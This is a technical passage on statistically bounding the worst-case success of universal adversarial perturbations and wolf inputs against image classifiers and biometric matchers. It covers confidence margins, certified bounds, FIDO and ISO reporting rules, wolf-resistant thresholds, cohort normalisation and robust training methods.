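Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. If an evaluator tests one candidate, chosen beforehand, on n fresh cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 4.3 percentage points. The evolved fingerprint's 22.5% was measured on 360 people, so its margin is 7.2 points and the true rate could be between 15.3% and 29.7%.

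If the evaluator picks the best of K candidates on the test cases themselves, the margin has to hold for all K at once, because any of them might have won. Allowing each candidate a failure probability of δ/K keeps the total at δ or less, and the margin becomes

√( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) ).

For 1,000 cases, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is 5.8 points with 20 candidates, 7.3 with a thousand and 9.4 with a million. The attacker in the example overstated his success by 5 points. The margin is larger because it has to hold for every true rate, including those near 50%, where measured rates vary most by chance.

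The formula applies only if the list of candidates doesn't depend on the test cases. Evolutionary and gradient searches build each candidate from earlier scores, so K would have to count every candidate the search could have produced with different scores. A photograph with 150,528 colour values, each of which may change by a whole number from −10 to 10, has 21¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible perturbations. With 1,000 images the margin would be about 1,500 points, and reducing it to 10 points would take about 23 million images. Running the search on one set of images and testing the winner, or a shortlist of 20, on another takes far fewer images.

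The cases also have to be independent. Ten photographs of one person are not, so a face study should compute the margin from the number of people, not the number of photographs.

For very low success rates, Hoeffding's margin is much too wide. If a candidate fails on all of n fresh cases, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the rule of three). For 1,000 cases, that limit is 0.3%. If a million candidates on a fixed list all fail on the same 1,000 cases, the limit that holds for all of them at once is 1.7%.

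### From a certified sample to the population

A certified bound on a sample also needs a margin before it applies to the population, but this margin doesn't grow with the number of allowed perturbations. Let v* be the perturbation that causes the most errors over the whole population, with error rate M. Nobody knows v*, but it doesn't depend on which images happen to be in the sample, so it counts as a single candidate chosen beforehand. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on the sample is at least M − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The certified bound U holds for every allowed perturbation, including v*, so U is at least as high as that rate. Therefore

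M ≤ U + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The formula has 1/δ instead of 2/δ because only an error in one direction could make the bound fail. At 95% confidence, the margin is 12.2 points for 100 images and 3.9 for 1,000. Zeng and colleagues derived a guarantee of this kind from 1,000 MNIST images at 90% confidence, for which the formula gives a margin of 3.4 points.

If the verifier can handle only 100 images at a time, the evaluator can divide 1,000 images into ten batches and average the ten certified bounds. This in effect lets the attacker use a different perturbation for each batch, so the average is still an upper bound on the error that any single perturbation could cause on all 1,000 images.

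The network must be finished before the evaluator samples the images, because a network trained on those images may perform better on them than on new ones. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves a bound that holds for all settings of the model's parameters at once, so it also covers a model trained on the sample. However, the bound is for a different attacker, who may shift the whole distribution of inputs by a limited amount.

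### Why to publish both bounds

An attack gives a lower bound on the maximum, and a certificate gives an upper bound. Suppose a perturbation causes 60% errors on 1,000 fresh images, and a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation causes more than 75% errors on the same images. If we allow each bound a 2.5% chance of failure, each needs a margin of 4.3 percentage points. With 95% confidence, the worst-case universal error is between 55.7% and 79.3%.

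Either figure alone is easy to misread. A developer who publishes only attack results can make a product look safer by searching less. Publishing only a certificate can make a sound network look broken if the verifier's approximations are loose. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, could certify almost nothing about one network that had withstood all three of their attacks. Resistance to attacks doesn't guarantee a good certificate. Xu and Singh report that training based on a lower bound, much like ordinary adversarial training, did not achieve good certified accuracy against universal perturbations.

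For most large networks, no verifier can prove an upper bound below 100%. Developers should still publish that bound alongside the highest success rate they measured, because "between 60% and 100%" is more honest than "60%".

The attack and the certificate must use the same population and the same definition of success, but their size limits can differ. For a limit of 10, a perturbation of size 8 gives a lower bound on the maximum because the limit allows it, and a certificate for size 16 gives an upper bound because it covers every smaller perturbation. An attack of size 16 and a certificate for size 3 can't be combined, because the attack gives a lower bound only for limits of 16 or more and the certificate gives an upper bound only for limits of 3 or less.

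### What a report has to state

A success rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what the attacker was allowed to do and how hard the evaluator searched. This table describes two invented tests in enough detail:

| Item | Face matcher | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed inputs | any picture shown to the camera on a screen | one pattern added to every photograph |
| Size limit | none | 10 per pixel value, on the 0–255 scale |
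| Population | 1,000 people not used in the search, one template each | 1,000 ImageNet photographs not used in the search |
| Threshold | the setting with a FAR of 0.1% and an FRR of 2% | none, the highest-scoring label wins |
| Success | the system accepts the picture | the label is wrong |
| Attacker's knowledge | similarity scores, but nothing about the victim | the complete network |
| Search effort | 5 runs of 22,000 faces on 2,000 other people | 5 runs of gradient ascent on 5,000 other photographs |
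| Tries | one | one |

Evaluators should include failed runs when they report the search effort, and should say which data they used to pick the best attack. If an evaluator tried 50 attacks and used the test images to pick the best one, the margin has to allow for K = 50.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies biometric products under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which illustrate two of the other items. They require laboratories to report the false acceptance rate (FAR) together with the threshold and the false rejection rate (FRR) at that threshold. A WAP needs the same context, since a system that rejects everybody has a WAP of zero.

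The rules also distinguish an attempt from a transaction, which may include several attempts and ends when the system accepts or rejects the user. A phone might allow five transactions before it requires a PIN. "One try" could therefore mean one picture or several, and the bound for k tries must count tries in the same unit as the success rate.

### The worst artefact in a laboratory test

Testing standards for biometrics already include a maximum, but it is taken over a short list of attacks. The second edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2023), which covers deception at the sensor, groups artefacts into species, meaning objects that share a production method but copy different people's characteristics. For example, fake fingerprints of the same material with different ridge patterns form one species. The standard defines the acceptance rate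 for each species and for the most successful species at a given "attack potential", a measure of the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation.

An ISO example shows why the average isn't enough. A laboratory presents ten species of artefact 100 times each to two systems. The first detects every artefact of nine species and none of the tenth, while the second detects 85% of each species. The first has the better average, 90% against 85%, but an attacker who learns of the tenth species can defeat it every time. Measured on its worst species, the first system has a failure rate of 100%, compared with 15% for the second.

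If the laboratory had not thought of the tenth species, the first system's worst measured failure rate would have been 0%, even though an artefact that always works existed. More presentations of the other nine wouldn't have revealed it. The highest rate over tested species can therefore be lower than the maximum over all inputs. According to the standard, error rates from one set of species can't be assumed to apply to another. It estimates that current materials alone allow tens of thousands of fingerprint species, which would take hundreds of thousands of presentations to test properly.

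The rate for a species also averages over its specimens, and the best specimen may do much better than the rest. But a traditional artefact copies the victim's own face or finger, whereas WAP assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the victim. The worst species rate can therefore be higher or lower than WAP.

Version 4.1 of the FIDO requirements, which FIDO Alliance's *Resource Documentation* lists as active, sets a limit for every species. For login devices, the laboratory tests 14 species, and the product may accept at most 15% of attacks with each species at BioLevels 1 and 1+, or 7% at BioLevels 2 and 2+. A draft from January 2018 allowed one species at each of two attack levels to exceed the usual limit of 20%, as long as it stayed below 50%. For remote face checks, FIDO Alliance now limits both the maximum, to 7% for any species, and the average, to less than 4% over all attacks.

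These attack tests require only 15 people. If repeated attacks on the same person always had the same outcome, an attack species that failed against all 15 could still have a true success rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence.

For ordinary impostors, the stricter FIDO levels require a test to show with 80% confidence that the FAR is at most one in 10,000. (The document's table lists this requirement for BioLevels 1+ and 2+, but its text lists it for 2 and 2+. The table is more plausible, because BioLevel 2 requires only 25 people, which is too few to show such a low rate.) A test with 245 people gives 29,890 pairs, and if none of them match, the upper limit on the FAR is about 0.005%. But a single fixed input can be compared with only 245 people's templates. Even if it matched none of them, the upper limit on its success rate would be 0.66%, more than a hundred times higher.

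A product can also pass with some errors. When there are errors, the laboratory estimates the upper limit from at least 1,000 random resamples of the test data, choosing people first and then their templates and transactions. In a simulation with 245 people and five transactions each, the FIDO Alliance found that 23 errors in 298,900 comparisons were still acceptable. A rough calculation suggests that a product would pass if its only errors were ten matches from a single transaction, even though that one sample would have matched 4% of the other people. The document notes that the FAR provides no information about dedicated attacks.

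The second edition of ISO/IEC 19792, on security evaluation of biometric systems, has one clause on "synthesized wolf biometric samples" in its analysis of threats and another in its evaluation of vulnerabilities, both separate from the clauses on artefacts (ISO, 2025). These clauses matter because ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the sensor, not a vein pattern or embedding sent directly to the matcher. For remote face checks, FIDO requires the vendor to document its protections against such injected data and the laboratory to verify the documentation, so a product can meet this requirement without anyone searching for a wolf.

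## Can a classifier be built so that no single input succeeds often?

In theory, a matching system can keep every input's success rate below a chosen limit by rejecting any input that matches too many people. A classifier that must label every image can't do this, so its designers try to lower the worst-case universal error through training.

### A separate threshold for each input

A conventional matcher applies one threshold to everybody. Inuma and colleagues instead give each input s its own. Let P_s(x) be the probability that a random user's template lies at a distance of less than x from s. The designer picks a limit δ for the wolf attack probability (WAP) and sets

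τ_s = the largest x for which P_s(x) < δ.

Suppose there are ten templates, the limit is 25%, and the three templates closest to s are at distances 0.20, 0.31 and 0.33. At x = 0.33, two of the ten templates (20%) are closer than x. Any larger x would include the third and raise the share to at least 30%, so τ_s is 0.33. The threshold is stricter for an input with many templates nearby than for an isolated one.

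The proof that WAP stays below δ is short. The matcher accepts s against a random template with probability P_s(τ_s), which is below δ by construction. A physical object w can produce different readings on different occasions because of noise, so its success rate is an average over those readings:

AR_w = Σ over s of Pr[w produces s] × P_s(τ_s) < δ.

An average of numbers below δ is also below δ. This is true of every object, human or artificial, including the best one.

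The proof doesn't need the triangle inequality, so it also covers rules like the one for finger veins. The all-ambiguous vein pattern is at distance 0 from every template, so P_s(x) jumps from 0 to 100% as soon as x exceeds 0, and the pattern's threshold is 0. No distance is below 0, so the matcher always rejects the pattern.

### When the distances are normally distributed

The threshold has a simple formula if the distances from s to the templates follow a normal distribution with mean m_s and standard deviation σ_s. Inuma and colleagues choose one number α for the whole system and set

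τ_s = m_s + α σ_s.

The acceptance rate is then the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point α standard deviations from its mean. This share depends only on α, so every input has the same acceptance rate and WAP equals the average.

Take two inputs with the same mean distance but different spreads, and let α be −5:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance to templates | 0.5 | 0.5 |
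| Standard deviation | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Acceptance at a fixed threshold of 0.35 | 2.9 in ten million | 0.6% |
| Own threshold | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Acceptance at own threshold | 2.9 in ten million | 2.9 in ten million |

The fixed threshold is five standard deviations below A's mean but only 2.5 below B's. B therefore succeeds more than 20,000 times as often, although it is no closer to the templates on average.

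Daugman's iris system already adjusts its threshold in a similar way. It measures distance as the share of compared bits that differ, and uses the threshold 1/2 + α′/√k, where k is the number of bits not hidden by eyelids or reflections and α′ is a negative constant. If the bits were independent and equally likely to agree or differ, the standard deviation would be 1/(2√k), and this would be the same rule. An iris image with a quarter as many visible bits would have twice the standard deviation, like B compared with A. But the bits of real irises are not independent, so two inputs with the same k can have different standard deviations and still get the same threshold.

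### False rejections and unknown distributions

B's stricter threshold also applies when a genuine user submits B. Suppose a genuine user's readings have an average distance of 0.15 from her own template, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold of 0.35 rejects about 0.003% of them, but a threshold of 0.20 rejects 16%. Setting α = −4 is a reasonable compromise. It gives B a threshold of 0.26, which rejects 1.4% of the genuine readings. Every input then succeeds against 0.003% of templates, about 200 times less often than B succeeded at the fixed threshold.

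In their companion paper, Inuma and colleagues accept this drawback, arguing that a matcher secure against wolves will inevitably reject some genuine users whose readings look suspicious. They add that the system can be both accurate and secure if α makes the false acceptance rate (FAR) and false rejection rate (FRR) equal, though the shared rate isn't necessarily low. In *A Theoretical Framework for Constructing Matching Algorithms Secure against Wolf Attack*, Inuma, Otsuka and Imai (2013) make the stronger claim that the FRR can stay low enough without any loss of security if the scores for each input are normally distributed.

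There is also a lower limit on δ. In a population of n users, a reading that matches its owner's template already succeeds on one random claim in n, so if δ is below 1/n, the general rule has to reject owners' readings too. A limit of 2.9 in ten million therefore makes sense only for a population of more than about 3.5 million. Inuma's group meets this condition because it defines the population as all human beings.

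The designer also has to know the distribution of distances for every input an attacker might submit, which is a harder problem. If B's true standard deviation is 0.066 instead of 0.06, B will succeed nearly ten times as often as planned at its threshold of 0.20. If the distances aren't normally distributed, the mean and standard deviation guarantee only that at most 1/(1 + α²) of the templates are within the threshold (Cantelli's inequality), which is 3.8% for α = −5. Most inputs will succeed far less often than that, but an attacker will look for the exceptions.

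### Counting matches with other users

A system with a database of users can count an input's matches directly, without a model of the distances. Kojima, Shigetomi and colleagues, in *A Matching Algorithm Secure against the Wolf Attack in Biometric Authentication Systems*, propose the following check:

1. Compare the input with the template of the person the user claims to be, and reject it if they don't match.
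2. Compare the input with the templates of all other users.
3. Accept it if it matches fewer than T of them, and reject it otherwise.

With n users, this guarantees that

WAP ≤ T/(n − 1).

If an artificial input matches k templates in step 1 and k is at most T, it gets in under k of the n possible names. If k is larger than T, it always fails step 3. Its success rate is therefore at most T/n. An enrolled user can claim only n − 1 false names, so the formula's bound for their own sample is slightly higher.

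The check only adds rejections, so it can't raise the false acceptance rate. It can raise the false rejection rate, because a genuine user's sample may match too many other people. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the number of other people a genuine sample matches, and write the threshold as T = μ + aσ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the false rejection rate rises by at most 1/a².

For example, suppose a system has 10,001 users and a FAR of 0.01%, so a genuine sample matches one other person on average. If σ is also 1, choosing T = 11 gives a = 10. WAP is then at most 0.11%, and the FRR rises by at most one percentage point. The increase would be far smaller if false matches were independent, because a genuine sample would then match 11 or more other people only about once in 100 million attempts. But some people resemble many others, as Doddington and colleagues found for voices,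 and this makes σ larger. With σ = 5, the same FRR guarantee requires T = 51, which allows a WAP of up to 0.51%.

Kojima and colleagues combine the two bounds into one equation:

(WAP bound − FAR) × √(FRR bound − old FRR) = σ/(n − 1).

Halving the gap between the WAP bound and the FAR therefore quadruples the possible increase in the FRR. Both the gap and the increase can be small if σ is small compared with the number of users, as Kojima and colleagues expect it to be for accurate biometrics. They prove these results but do not test the check on real data, and they name iris recognition as a case for future work.

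The check looks promising against the master faces that Shmelkin and colleagues evolved. Their best single face for FaceNet matched 16.6% of new people, which would be about 950 of the 5,749 people in the database. With T = 58, the system would reject that face whichever name the attacker claimed, and no other input could succeed against more than about 1% of users. An attacker could still look for a face that matches just under the limit.

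The disadvantage is that every login requires a comparison with the whole database. A phone with a single owner has no other templates, so the manufacturer would have to supply strangers' templates. The bound would then limit matches with those strangers, and would apply to owners only to the extent that the strangers represent them.

### Cohort normalisation in speaker and face recognition

Many speaker recognition systems already compare each input with strangers, but for a different reason. Recording conditions can shift all of a recording's similarity scores up or down, so a single threshold doesn't suit every recording. Engineers correct for this with a cohort, a collection of samples from other people. *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026) describes several versions. In test normalisation, or T-norm, the system replaces the similarity score r by

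r′ = (r − μ_t)/σ_t,

where μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the new recording's scores against the cohort.

Requiring r′ to be at least θ is the same as requiring r to be at least μ_t + θσ_t. Inuma and colleagues use this threshold for normal distributions, with the sign reversed because a high similarity corresponds to a small distance. T-norm should therefore reduce WAP too, if the cohort represents the enrolled users well.

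It would also weaken the voice attack by Ohki and Otsuka, in which a very large vector matched about half of all speakers. Making the vector ten times larger multiplies its scores, their mean and their standard deviation by about ten, which leaves r′ nearly unchanged. If θ is 4, Cantelli's inequality implies that an input of any size can match at most 1/17 of the cohort, or 5.9%.

Z-norm makes the same correction for the enrolled speaker, which helps with lambs but not with wolves. Symmetric normalisation (S-norm) averages the two normalised scores, so it removes only part of a wolf's advantage. Suppose ordinary inputs and templates have a mean similarity of 0 to other people, a wolf has a mean of 0.4, and all the standard deviations are 0.1. With a raw threshold of 0.4, an ordinary input matches 0.003% of templates and the wolf matches 50%. T-norm with θ = 4 reduces the wolf's rate to 0.003%.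 Under S-norm with the same θ, the wolf matches at a raw score of 0.6 or more, which happens for 2.3% of templates, about 700 times the ordinary rate.

Current systems often use adaptive S-norm, which calculates the mean and standard deviation from only the highest cohort scores (*Pushing the Frontiers of Self-Distillation Prototypes Network with Dimension Regularization*, 2025). *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification* (2026) refines this method by giving less weight to unreliable cohort samples.

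The benefit for ordinary speakers depends on the cohort. In *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence*, normalisation with an outside cohort raised the correct identification rate by about four percentage points on one set of recordings, at a FAR of 1%. It didn't help under synthetic test conditions, where there was little variation to correct and the cohort sounded unlike the test recordings.

*Identities, Not Pairs* (2026) proves an upper limit on the FAR for face and speaker systems that use S-norm or any other symmetric cohort-based score. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but it requires new inputs to be exchangeable with those used for calibration, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. An input that an attacker has searched for doesn't meet this condition, so the limit doesn't apply to WAP.

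### Why thresholds don't help a classifier that must answer

An image classifier calculates a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. T-norm would subtract the same number from every score and divide the results by the same positive number, so the order of the scores and the classifier's answer would stay the same. T-norm helps a matcher because a matcher compares a score with a threshold, whereas a classifier only compares its scores with each other.

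Correcting each label's score separately, as Z-norm does for each enrolled speaker, can change which label the classifier returns. For instance, it could make it harder to reach the few dominant labels that universal perturbations push most images into. But the classifier would then return its second choice, which may also be wrong. The proof for matchers works because a stricter threshold always leads to more rejections, and a rejection never lets an attacker in. A classifier without a "don't know" answer can't replace errors with rejections.

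Even if a classifier can answer "don't know", the methods for matchers don't carry over directly. A matcher receives the wolf itself and can count how many templates it matches, but a classifier receives an image with the perturbation already added, and that image alone doesn't show how the same perturbation would affect others. The classifier could check many images from one camera for a suspicious pattern, such as an unusually common label. But an attacker who only wants to stop a car from reading road signs still succeeds if the classifier answers "don't know".

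### Training against one shared perturbation

The alternative is to train the network so that shared perturbations do less damage. Shafahi and colleagues describe this as a game in which the network's weights minimise the average loss while a shared perturbation v maximises it. Their universal adversarial training repeats these steps:

1. Add the current v to every image in a batch.
2. Adjust the weights to reduce the average loss.
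3. Change v in the direction that increases the average loss, and cut it back to the size limit.
4. Keep v and continue with the next batch.

Standard adversarial training searches for a new perturbation for every image, usually in several steps. Universal training keeps improving a single perturbation, so it takes only about twice as long as ordinary training. A faster version updates the weights and the perturbation from the same calculation, which adds almost no time to ordinary training.

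The researchers then searched for new universal perturbations against each trained network. Perturbations could change pixel values by at most 8 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet:

| Data and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| | per-image adversarial | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| | universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |
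| | universal, low-cost | 93.5% | 86.1% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| | universal | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| | universal, low-cost | 48.4% | 28.3% |

On CIFAR-10, universal training lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and raised accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 91.8%. Per-image training also protected the network well, as expected, since the universal error can't exceed the per-input error, but it lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. On AlexNet, universal training lowered clean accuracy by about seven points. A better search for attacks might lower the accuracies under attack.

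A more recent method defends an already trained network without generating any universal perturbations. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) noticed that a universal perturbation concentrates activity in a few neurons in the network's deeper layers. They measure this concentration by entropy, which is low when a few neurons dominate. They alter clean images to lower the entropy, then fine-tune the network to label the altered images correctly. The method needs no more than 5% of the training data.

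Sun and colleagues tested it on seven networks, using perturbations designed to produce one chosen label. On average, the share of images that received this label fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, accuracy under attack rose from 12.6% to 69.3%, and clean accuracy fell by about two points. TRADES, an established form of per-image adversarial training, averaged 81.6% accuracy under attack over six networks but reduced clean accuracy by 11 points.

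The results for the repaired networks may be too optimistic, because Sun and colleagues appear to have reused perturbations made for the original networks. An attacker would search again on the repaired network, as Shafahi's team did. The result in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) may also be too optimistic. Its universal perturbation produced the chosen label on only 5.9% of images against a robustly trained ImageNet network with 78.0% clean accuracy, but the attack used another model, CLIP, as a stand-in for the target.

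### Training for a certificate

Because adversarially trained networks are hard to certify, Xu and Singh developed CITRUS, which trains a network so that a verifier can prove a useful limit on its universal error.

Certified training usually starts with a range for each pixel value and calculates the resulting range for every neuron, layer by layer, up to each label's score. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label, no change within the pixel ranges can cause a mistake. Training then widens the gap between these scores. But making the ranges narrow enough for a proof usually reduces clean accuracy a lot.

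CITRUS reduces this drawback by ignoring perturbations that fool the network on only one image. For each image in a batch of five, it finds a harmful perturbation and adds it to the other four images. It then puts a small interval around each altered image and trains the network to label everything inside correctly. This training tends to include perturbations that work on several images and leave out those that work on only one.

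On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8, leaving out each image's own perturbation raised clean accuracy from 50.2% to 63.1%, while certified accuracy barely changed, going from 40.1% to 39.9%.

The small intervals don't cover every allowed perturbation, so training alone gives no guarantee. Xu and Singh get the guarantee by running a verifier afterwards on groups of five test images. The average over the groups is a valid bound for the whole test set.

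The table compares CITRUS with SABR and TAPS, two certified training methods designed for per-image perturbations. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy against shared perturbations.

| Data and limit | SABR | TAPS | CITRUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit 2 | 79.2% / 65.4% | 79.8% / 66.6% | 83.5% / 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, limit 8 | 52.4% / 41.6% | 52.8% / 40.9% | 63.1% / 39.9% |
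| TinyImageNet, limit 1 | 28.9% / 21.5% | 29.0% / 24.7% | 35.6% / 26.3% |

CITRUS has the best clean accuracy in all three tests, but both older methods have slightly higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8. Its main contribution is therefore to reduce the clean accuracy lost to certification, not to raise certified accuracy by much. CITRUS took 1,185 minutes to train in that CIFAR-10 test, compared with about 238 for SABR.

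For universal adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Xu and Singh list a clean accuracy of 94.3% and a certified accuracy of 0.9%. Shafahi and colleagues report 91.6% accuracy under attack for a network with the same clean accuracy. If these figures describe the same network, its worst-case universal error on the test set is between 8.4% and 99.1%. The CITRUS network's worst-case universal error is between 36.9% and 60.1%, based on its clean and certified accuracy. CITRUS has a much lower proven upper limit on this error, but it mislabels 36.9% of unaltered images, over four times the 8.4% that the other network mislabeled under the strongest attack Shafahi's team found.
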